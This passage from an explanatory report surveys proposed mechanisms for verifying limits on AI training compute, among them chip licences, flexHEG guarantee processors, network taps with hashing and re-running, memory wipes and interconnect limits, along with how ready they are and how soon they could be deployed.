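6. At zero, the chip stops and looks for a new licence.

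A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second uses up an allowance of 10^15 cycles in just under seven days. The month-long run would need five licences for each chip, or 50,000 in total. If the regulator issued the licences under a cap, they could serve as compute permits.

In a version by researchers at RAND, a think tank, the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this to Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock features of chips they already own. Intel's product shows that this kind of licensing can work commercially, but not that it would hold up against smugglers.

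Each check in step 3 blocks a different kind of cheating. The signature prevents forgery, the identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the licence number prevents reuse. Reuse is the hardest to prevent, because the chip needs a memory that its owner can't reset to an earlier state. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence burns one, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out in less than two years. The regulator could issue larger licences, but then it would take longer to cut off a chip. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts, and the regulator could sign a licence that works only with that number.

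An owner might also save up licences to keep using the chip after the regulator stops issuing them. The regulator could make this harder by issuing new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. Under this design, even honest owners lose any unused allowance when the chip loses power.

An owner can easily block a signal telling a chip to switch off, so it is more reliable to require regular licences and have the chip stop when none arrives.

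Petrie thought a firmware update might be enough to add licensing to existing chips. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, though they don't specify how much secure memory is free. But a firmware lock has few parts, so an attacker with the right equipment may have to defeat only one of them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across thousands of small "security blocks". Each block controls some essential function, such as addition or data routing, and has its own random numbers, licence check and allowance. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks store only a public key, so there is no secret to extract.

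Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Issuing licences would be a greater burden. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day, would need two billion licences a day. Software could issue them, but the system would have to be extremely reliable. The design has not been built, and it would require new chips.

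### The flexHEG design

Each mechanism described so far applies one kind of rule. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would be a programmable device that could check many kinds. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a series of reports for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

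The main component is the guarantee processor, a small computer that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, so it can record, encrypt, sign or block them. The processor's design would be published for anyone to inspect, while the AI chip's design could stay secret.

The developer's software could declare each operation as the AI chip performs it, and the guarantee processor could check these declarations by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. For an early version, they favour building it into the network card, which operators can replace without redesigning the AI chip. The card handles traffic between servers and can also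 read the AI chip's memory.

A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. It might contain a fine conductive mesh, whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the secret keys so that the device could no longer sign anything, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing its internal fuses. A battery would keep the sensors running if the owner cut the power. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

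IBM already sells small security processors in similar enclosures. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200, and the cooling has to pass through the enclosure.

The rules are software on the guarantee processor. The processor accepts a new version only if enough of the designated parties have signed it, for example three out of five. Choosing those parties is a political question. Owners might not install a rule they disliked, so the chip could also require a regularly renewed licence that specifies the oldest version of the rules it may run. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months.

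Nobody has built a complete flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, and existing chips have some of the necessary encryption and attestation features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests adapting existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

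### Adding up one training run

Even perfect meters on every chip might not reveal a large training run. In the month-long example, each of the 10,000 chips does about 10^21 FLOP. The readings would be the same if the chips had trained 10,000 small models or spent most of the month answering users' questions. An operator could also divide a large run into several shorter ones, pass the partly trained model from one to the next, and report them as unrelated projects. The verifier also needs to know which chips' work went into the same model.

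FlexHEG would solve this by attaching the count to the data. Each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate count for every chip that has contributed to its current results. When it sends data to another chip, it sends the log too. The receiving processor adds any entries missing from its own log, and if both logs list the same chip, it keeps the higher count.

The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. By the end of training, the log attached to the model's weights covers every chip whose work could have influenced them.

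Petrie and Aarne calculate that one of these logs covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, whereas a full record of the operations in a 100,000-chip cluster would grow by a gigabyte every second. Total compute is therefore one of the easier things for a flexHEG to verify.

The weak point is outside data, because an operator could export a half-trained model, disguise it as training data and load it again with its compute count back at zero. One defence is for an auditor to inspect training data in advance and sign its hash, so that the guarantee processors can recognise it. Another is to hold new data for a set period before it can be used. If a cluster halted every run at 10^26 FLOP and accepted only outside data that was at least three months old, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, which adds more than two years. The cluster could still accept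 small amounts of unexplained data freely, as long as the log recorded the running total.

A developer could also train parts of a system as separate models, keeping each part's count low, and combine them later. Petrie and colleagues expect this to make the system less capable, and think regulators could account for it by setting lower limits. Their expectation is a guess about future model designs and could be wrong.

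It is harder to prove that a large run did not happen. The operator has to account for all of its chips' time, including idle time, and show that none of it went into such a run. This can work only for data centres that the verifier knows about.

### What stays private

The detailed logs can stay on the operator's machines. The guarantee processors can combine them and sign a single statement, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train". The verifier can trust this statement without learning the exact amount of compute, the model's design or the data.

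On-chip reporting and limits work only for claims that a device can check automatically. A limit on FLOP qualifies, but "this model is safe" usually doesn't, because nobody can define "safe" precisely enough. A device also can't check intentions, because the same computation can find a security flaw for someone who wants to fix it and for someone who wants to exploit it. For claims like these, the developer would have to let people examine the records, perhaps in a controlled room from which they could take nothing away.

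David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEGs, originally hoped for much stronger privacy. The devices would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, and even governments wouldn't know where they were. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions. New hardware is bound to have flaws, so inspectors would need to visit the devices, which requires a register of their locations.

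### Verifying rules or enforcing them

If a flexHEG only verifies, its owner can still break a rule but then can't produce a signed statement of compliance. It is up to governments or treaty partners to respond. A flexHEG that also enforces would block the operation that would take a training run over the limit.

Verification needs less physical security than enforcement. A chip's enclosure only has to show that someone tampered with it if inspectors will eventually check it, whereas enforcement requires the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can get around the rule.

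Limits enforced by the chip itself work even on people who don't fear punishment, such as terrorists. But errors would be more disruptive than with reporting alone, because a false alarm could halt a legitimate training run. Whoever set the rules would also gain direct power over other people's chips.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option, a binding commitment. An owner voluntarily puts its chips under a set of rules for a fixed period and can't remove the rules early, and the chips can prove to others that they are bound this way. Two rival states could each make this commitment on condition that the other did too. Neither would have to accept rules written by an outside body, though each would have to trust the other's hardware.

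An enforcing device could also have a baseline ruleset, which would allow some work to continue even if the owner's licence ran out. It might let owners use small clusters or run models that regulators had already approved. This would protect owners from a regulator that withheld licences unfairly. But the baseline has to be hard to revoke, so regulators couldn't force owners to install a fix if someone found a loophole.

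## Can devices outside the chip check the work instead?

On-chip meters, licences and flexHEGs are useful to a verifier only if the verifier trusts the chip. A government regulating companies at home may be able to trust it, but the United States and China may never trust the same chip. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers have sabotaged a chip just by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no circuits, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Arms-control researchers also spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

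Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes monitoring what goes in and out of AI chips instead of trusting the chips themselves. The monitoring devices could be fitted to existing data centres, so there would be no need to wait years for new chips to reach the market. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

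The design assumes an operator who would like to cheat but can't risk getting caught, such as a government that has signed a treaty. Unlike an ordinary hacker, who can fail many times and still win by succeeding once, a treaty member has to escape detection every time it cheats. The verifier therefore only has to make cheating too risky to be worth trying, not impossible.

### Measuring the current

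An external device can be as simple as a current sensor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped one to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip ran a model (inference) or sat idle. A detector built only from recordings of this permitted work then flagged any current that didn't match them. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

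The test covered one chip and a very small model, and no operator adapted its tactics to the detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain. The detector also needs a clean recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without any sign that it is failing.

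Earlier in 2026, one experimenter had an AI model write a real training program whose power use traced a chosen picture fairly well. This suggests a determined operator could disguise training as something else. An electrical current sensor also can't show which model the chips are running or what people use it for, so the leading design relies on network traffic instead.

### Tapping the cables

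A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a data-centre cable. On optical fibre, a splitter can do the copying. In its simplest form, a splitter is two strands of glass fused together, and both sides can inspect it with a microscope because it contains no electronics. The German stock exchange already uses 60 devices to tap and record its trading network, so the basic technology is mature, but nobody has tested it against a hostile state.

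Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* compares two places to put the taps. At the edge of the data centre, they would record users' prompts, the models' answers and the operator's instructions. This traffic is light, and tapping it would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Taps on internal links would also pick up the data that chips exchange during training. Those links carry far more traffic and can't tolerate delays, so the taps would probably record only random samples, at about 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost.

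The tap sends the verifier only a hash of each piece of traffic, because the traffic itself contains customers' conversations and the operator's trade secrets.

### How a hash commits the operator

With the widely used hash function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. There is no practical way to find a different text with the same hash, or to work out the text from the hash except by guessing.

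Suppose a tap sees the message "hello" on Monday and sends its hash to the verifier. On Friday the verifier asks the operator for the original message. The operator has to produce "hello", because any other text would give a different hash. So once a message has passed the tap, the operator can't rewrite the record of it.

Hashing does not hide a short message such as "Hello", because the verifier could hash every word in the dictionary until one matched. The same problem affects AI models that send their answers one token at a time. A model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 network packets together, which leaves too many combinations to guess.

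Their paper also gives an example of the index the operator would keep. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31. If the verifier asks about the first hash, the operator knows it must supply both prompts and both answers.

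The operator has to store all this traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million of hard drives. This is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and compression or more efficient message formats could reduce it substantially.

### From a hash to a verdict

The full check works as follows:

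1. The tap hashes traffic as it passes and sends the hashes to the verifier.
2. A splitter on the tap's output gives the operator a copy. The operator recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator stores the original traffic, with an index of what each hash covers.
4. The verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them.
5. The operator sends those records to a sealed facility inside the data centre.
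6. Computers in the facility hash the records again and compare the results with the hashes from the tap.
7. They re-run the declared computation and check that it gives the recorded output. They also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
8. The facility releases a very short result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

The sealed facility has the same trust problem as the chips, because it needs computers that can read the operator's secrets. Cankaya would use at least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them receive the same records, and nothing leaves the facility unless they agree. Each system can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation without trusting them. A small, simple computer gives the chips the inputs and compares their results with the recorded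 output. The chips never receive the recorded output, so a sabotaged chip couldn't copy it to fake a match.

A failed check doesn't always mean cheating. An operator that can't produce a record matching the hash has failed outright. But if the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied, or a software fault or cosmic ray may have caused the mismatch. The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation, but the verifier must reject some excuses to deter cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

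### How many records to check

Re-running everything would take a second data centre, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Each check has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a true record, so (1 − f)^n is the chance that all n checks do. If 1% of records are false and the verifier checks 300:

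1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 1 − 0.049 = 95.1%

If 1% of the records are false, a verifier who checks 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding a false one, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. If only 0.1% are false, 300 samples give a 26% chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to reach 95%.

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so checking a huge data centre takes no more samples than checking a small one. But a small share of a huge data centre's work is still a lot. In an example from Cankaya, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 1% of that is 170 million. Even 10,000 clean samples would rule out only a false share above 0.03%, or about five million requests a day.

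The formula also assumes that the re-run always detects a false record. If it detected only half of them, 300 samples would have a 78% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of records, instead of 95%. A bigger problem is that sampling can't find work that leaves no record. Cankaya and colleagues expect that an operator whose records pass the checks would have had little spare computing time for secret jobs. This is more convincing for a busy cluster than for one that is often idle.

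### Getting the same answer twice

Comparing a re-run with the original is hard because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

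The software chooses the order partly based on the batch size, the number of requests the chip handles together, so the same prompt can give slightly different results at busy and quiet times. A verifier could accept near matches, but then an operator could hide information in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues consider information hidden in a model's outputs the largest remaining gap in their design.

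The differences are mostly predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got bit-for-bit identical results by holding constant the type of chip, the software, the model's number format, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips. The only exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of the conditions that matter, only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the operator would have to log one extra number each time the model runs, which adds negligible overhead. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia chip, so the verifier wouldn't need the same hardware.

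Developers can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for a version that the company Thinking Machines published in 2025, and minimal overhead for the one DeepSeek uses in its V4 model. A participant in the debate over Plan A, described below, put Thinking Machines' overhead at 5%. With any of these overheads, exact re-running looks practical for inference.

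Replay is less certain to work for training. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a single unpredictable component in the software breaks exact replay, and that any update can introduce one. Reproducing one model's answers is much easier than reproducing every training run in a large fleet, year after year.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. They let the operator prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain output without revealing the private data behind it. The proofs are slow to produce, and one published system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. But here too, the verifier can check a sample instead of all the work. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that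 less than 0.028% of the inference broke the rules.

### Closing other routes

Taps are useful only if nearly all communication goes through them. The operator owns the building and might try to get data out some other way. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that enclosures, sensors, jamming and inspections could together limit hidden communication to a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, moving a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

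MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has tested the full set of defences, so it justifies little more than building a prototype.

The taps could also leak information. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would overwrite parts of the traffic that carry no content but could hide a message. It needs random numbers for this, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. So each side would commit to a number by sending its hash before either side revealed its number, which would prevent either from choosing a number after seeing the other's. The gateway would then combine the two numbers. The gateway is still a design, though its components exist.

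### Clusters that can serve models but not train them

A verifier could also use inference-only retrofitting, which means changing an existing cluster so that it can still run finished models but can't realistically train new ones. The main change is to restrict how much data the racks of chips can exchange. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that such limits depend only on the amount and rate of communication, whereas taps usually deal with its content. That makes the limits easier to reconcile with privacy.

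The limits work because text is small and training updates are enormous. One rough estimate is that a rack serving a language model needs to send and receive only a few megabytes per second. Suppose the verifier removes the fast network between racks and limits each rack to 10 megabytes per second on the remaining one. A full update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte. Sending it would take:

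10^12 bytes / 10^7 bytes per second = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds, so it would practically stop. The low-communication methods that weaken on-chip link limits would slow down less. Developers have used one to train a 72-billion-parameter model, compressing the updates 146-fold and sending them every 30 steps. If this also worked for a trillion parameters, and each step took ten seconds, a rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending. Training would be about ten times slower, which would seriously handicap developers but would not prevent it. Nobody knows whether the method would work across the thousands of racks that a leading model would need.

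### Wiping the memory

Memory wipes make low-communication training harder. When racks rarely exchange data, each one has to build up its own changes to the model over a long period. Those changes are lost if the verifier regularly requires the memory to be erased and lets the operator reload only approved models. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack could bring in at most 864 gigabytes of other data between daily wipes, or 36 gigabytes between hourly ones.

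To show that the memory holds no hidden data, the operator has to fill it with data that the verifier can check, leaving no room for anything else. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations and allows very little time to answer. An operator that had kept its own data would have to recompute the values it had no room to store, and the system makes this too slow to answer in time.

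In *Memory Wipes*, for example, the engineering company Amodo Design assumed that a reply could take up to one millisecond. Its processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the company arranged the data to make recomputing any missing value take at least 65,536 hashes.

Amodo has not yet wiped a full rack. It first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, and erased more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory, as well as an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and scaled up the results. For one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, it estimated that wiping would take 43 minutes, excluding disks. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, so filling the 15 terabytes of storage in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

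One reader interpreted Amodo Design's table of hard-to-reach storage to mean that such a wipe would leave over 100 terabytes of a rack untouched, mainly spare capacity inside the disks. Amodo expects a minimal operating system to bring the unwiped total below one gibibyte (about a gigabyte), though this is a goal rather than a measured result. Keeping disks out of the racks that run models would help, since disks cause most of the delay and most of the doubt about leftover space.

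### The debate over Plan A

The most detailed public argument about these methods concerns AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Alongside compute permits, it includes memory wipes, limits on communication between racks, and network taps combined with re-running the work.

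In summer 2026, a self-described non-expert published an assessment of how well these methods could restrict clusters to inference. One of the people behind the scheme answered its questions one by one, and other researchers joined the discussion.

| Question | Reply |
|---|---|
| How can strict data limits allow video, which produces heavy traffic? | No solution yet. Video coming in is a problem too, because a high limit could also let new model weights in. |
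| Why wipe memory if the verifier can check everything that leaves? | As a backup, in case some data gets out unchecked. |
| Isn't a 24-hour wipe too slow? | Keep disks outside the racks, which should reduce it to about 43 minutes, and quickly reload approved models. |
| How can the verifier tell whether a program is training? | It doesn't have to. It checks that the program and the model are on an approved list. |
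| Could re-running work on hardware that the verifier doesn't trust? | The plan doesn't need this, but it looks promising. Checking that the model is an approved one would be harder. |
| Would re-running leak the operator's secrets? | Possibly, especially if the parties want less openness than the plan assumes. How far leaks can be limited is an open question. |
| How much would exactly repeatable software slow things down? | Another open question. A different participant cited 5% from Thinking Machines and "minimal" overhead from DeepSeek. |
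| Are zero-knowledge proofs really too expensive if the verifier only samples? | Perhaps not. The plan's authors had overlooked sampling, but experts told them that long prompts could add a factor of about 10,000 to the cost. |

The approved list is probably the most useful of these options. Recognising every possible training program is very hard, but checking whether an approved program and model produced a given answer is fairly easy. But developers would need approval for each new model and each change to the software that runs it. The list also wouldn't stop people from using an approved model for something forbidden, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

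Devices outside the chip are less effective at protecting secrets. If data could leave the sealed facility at only one kilobit per second, a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years to leak, but a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. The limit would therefore do little to protect a company's ideas, which a rival government might value more than its models.

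The dispute over zero-knowledge proofs remained unsettled. The critic had measured an overhead of more than a million times on very small models and thought sampling made even this acceptable. When the reply pointed out how much computation long prompts would require, the critic questioned whether each proof had to cover the whole prompt. The reply also warned that bugs in existing proof systems have sometimes let people prove false statements.

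Both sides accepted that verification doesn't have to stop training completely. The AI Futures Project thinks governments might limit unmonitored compute to 0.1% of the world's total, at the optimistic end of its range. In that case, slowing training on monitored chips by more than 1,000 times would gain little, because a cheater could train as fast on the unmonitored ones. The earlier example achieved only a tenfold slowdown, so data limits would have to be combined with memory wipes or re-running.

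Many of these questions need experiments more than further debate. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration of inference-only retrofitting. Cankaya and colleagues think a test of the tapping and re-running system would need only one server running a model, one gateway and one server for checking, and that a small team of engineers could develop the gateway in a few months.

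## How secure and how ready is verification hardware?

Some of the mechanisms described so far run on chips that companies already own, while others exist only as designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari's April 2026 survey, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale based on "technology readiness levels", which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use.

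| Level | What exists | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product | Cloud billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | A design that needs engineering but no basic research | Ping-based location checks, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires R&D | A plausible idea with no working prototype | On-chip FLOP meters, flexHEGs, off-switches, proofs of how a developer trained a model |
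| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' signatures to start, link limits built into chips |

Several mechanisms appear at two levels of readiness. For example, compute licensing can be deployed as a reporting duty, but a licence that the chip itself enforces still needs R&D.

Ansari then asked which mechanisms would suit different kinds of agreement. A national regulator can start with billing records and identity checks, because it has legal power over the companies that supply them. A treaty needs evidence that doesn't depend on companies under the other government's control. The survey's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Four of the six core mechanisms in Ansari's treaty scheme (FLOP meters, proofs of training, flexHEGs and off-switches) still require R&D.

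The other two core mechanisms, physical inspections and controls on chipmaking equipment, are ready or nearly ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away if governments let them in.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work. Ansari tested none of the mechanisms and didn't survey experts, and secret projects may be further ahead than the literature suggests. A high rating doesn't mean a mechanism can resist cheating. Workload classification is rated deployable where cloud companies cooperate, but only near-term where operators disguise their work.

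### When the owner is a state

Verification hardware has to work when its owner is the attacker, whereas most security hardware protects its owner from outsiders. Under a treaty, the owner may be a government.

Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Companies trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly tamper with software, which existing protections could in principle prevent. Well-funded criminals or other non-state groups could also attack some chips physically. States have specialised laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter it.

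A state can also practise on spare chips until an attack works, and it controls the building and the staff. The protections on Nvidia's H100 were designed to keep cloud customers' data separate, and according to a RAND report that Ansari cites, they don't protect the chip's operation against physical attack. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that researchers, some with very small budgets, have repeatedly defeated security features in leading companies' products.

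Laboratory attacks are hard to scale, though, because they work on one chip at a time and the month-long training run in the first section needs 10,000 chips. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips individually. Sabotage during design or manufacturing is a bigger danger, because a single hidden flaw could affect every chip in a production run.

Ansari concludes that the hardware doesn't have to be perfectly tamper-proof. For companies and criminals, cheating has to cost more than complying. For states, tampering has to leave evidence that an inspector can find later, which is the same principle nuclear inspectors work on.

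Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also expect that the first flexHEG enclosures won't be perfectly tamper-proof. They propose that inspectors examine devices at random. If a state altered 10,000 of its million devices (1%) for a secret training run, 300 random inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device, by the same sampling formula as for network records. This assumes that inspectors always recognise an altered device.

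Random inspection is much better at enforcing a limit on compute than at stopping the state from stealing a model. Aarne and Petrie point out that theft may take just one compromised device, and 300 inspections among a million devices would have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

Aarne and Petrie propose other obstacles to tampering. Devices could log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Cameras could monitor the racks. At the factory, inspectors could test one in every thousand finished devices at random, which would give them a 63% chance of testing at least one from a sabotaged batch of 1,000. Customers would receive devices at random, so a saboteur couldn't arrange to buy the altered ones.

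Rival blocs that can't agree on one trusted processor could each make their own and put both in the device, which would lock if their outputs differed. The blocs could also build nested enclosures. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the security hardware would be affordable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues assume any one verification method might fail, and propose six that are largely independent. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

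Each layer would have to accomplish four things:

1. Confirm that the operator described its declared work accurately.
2. Confirm that the declared work followed the rules.
3. Show that known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. Show that there are no large hidden clusters.

A layer that does three of these very well and the fourth badly is weak, because a cheat will exploit the fourth. For example, even a perfect FLOP meter doesn't help against a data centre that nobody has found.

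Several layers of verification are more likely to catch a violation than one. If each layer independently has a 60% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one of three layers catches it is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. Layers can also protect each other. For example, a state that wanted to defeat the chips' security features would need engineers to do it, and any of them might reveal the effort.

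But the layers aren't fully independent. Chips locked against forbidden work, for instance, can rule out hidden clusters only if the verifier has already found the factories that could make unlocked chips. Power sensors also need help from another method. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, but limit it much more tightly if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. If several layers share a weak point, the true chance of detection is lower than 94%.

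The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need little new technology. A large project would also be hard to keep secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper lists 1,254. But a secret project could use a smaller, more carefully chosen team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed for AI research.

### Two views of on-chip security

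Baker and colleagues think the security features built into current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. Chip companies have strong reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security, and they rarely ask leading outside researchers to attack their products. Many flaws also can't be fixed once a chip has left the factory. Replacing the nearly four million data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

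Petrie and colleagues, who developed the flexHEG proposal, are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they concede that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they are mostly about different hardware. Baker and colleagues criticise features inside a fast, complicated chip whose maker the verifier may not trust. A flexHEG puts the checks in a separate processor with a published design. Baker and colleagues discuss versions of it among their off-chip methods, and they too prefer simple, open devices that engineers can design for security alone.

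They are more doubtful about tamper-proof enclosures, which they say face major technical challenges. No experiment has settled this, because no complete flexHEG exists for a skilled team to attack.

Ansari has a related doubt about Petrie's off-switch. The 40,000 transistors planned for each security block seem to Ansari too few to include the kinds of protection that payment cards need. Larger blocks might still be feasible, since the original ones would take up so little of the chip, but the published figure is probably too low.

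### How long it would take

Estimates of the lead time depend heavily on whether the scheme needs new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one type of flexHEG in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. If installation took another year, the first protected servers would be ready within about three years. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the Plan A scenario, gives one to two years for developing the verification technology.

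These estimates assume a serious effort, which has barely begun. According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024.

Mechanisms inside new chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough. If work started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

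This may be too late to make them compulsory. A few governments can impose rules on nearly all advanced chips only while very few companies make them. Ansari thinks this leverage could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones, though both dates are rough guesses.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and send the evidence to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. States wouldn't have to wait for companies to replace their AI chips before using it.

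### How fast new chips replace old ones

Suppose that from today every new AI chip has approved verification hardware, and no older chip does. The world starts with 15 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's estimate for January 2026. The total stock grows by 50% a year, and owners retire 10% of the remaining old chips each year.

After one year the total is 22.5 million. Of these, 13.5 million are old, so 9 million, or 40%, are compliant. After two years the total is 33.75 million, of which 12.15 million are old, and the compliant share is 64%. In general:

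compliant share after t years = 1 − ((1 − r) / (1 + g))^t

Here r is the share of old chips that owners retire each year, and g is the yearly growth of the total stock. With r at 10%, the growth rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly growth of stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | First year-end with a compliant majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 19% | 34% | Year 7 |
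| 10% | 18% | 33% | 55% | Year 4 |
| 50% | 40% | 64% | 87% | Year 2 |
| 100% | 55% | 80% | 96% | Year 1 |

At growth rates between 10% and 50%, compliant chips become the majority in two to four years. This excludes the time needed to develop the hardware and any period when factories still make non-compliant chips as well. A strict cap on compute would delay the changeover, because slower growth means fewer new chips. If the cap stopped growth, compliant chips would not become the majority until the seventh year.

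The percentages can also be misleading. In every row of the table, old chips equivalent to 9.8 million H100s are still in use after four years. At 50% growth they make up only 13% of the total, but they equal about two-thirds of the world's AI compute at the start of that period, so they need checks of their own.

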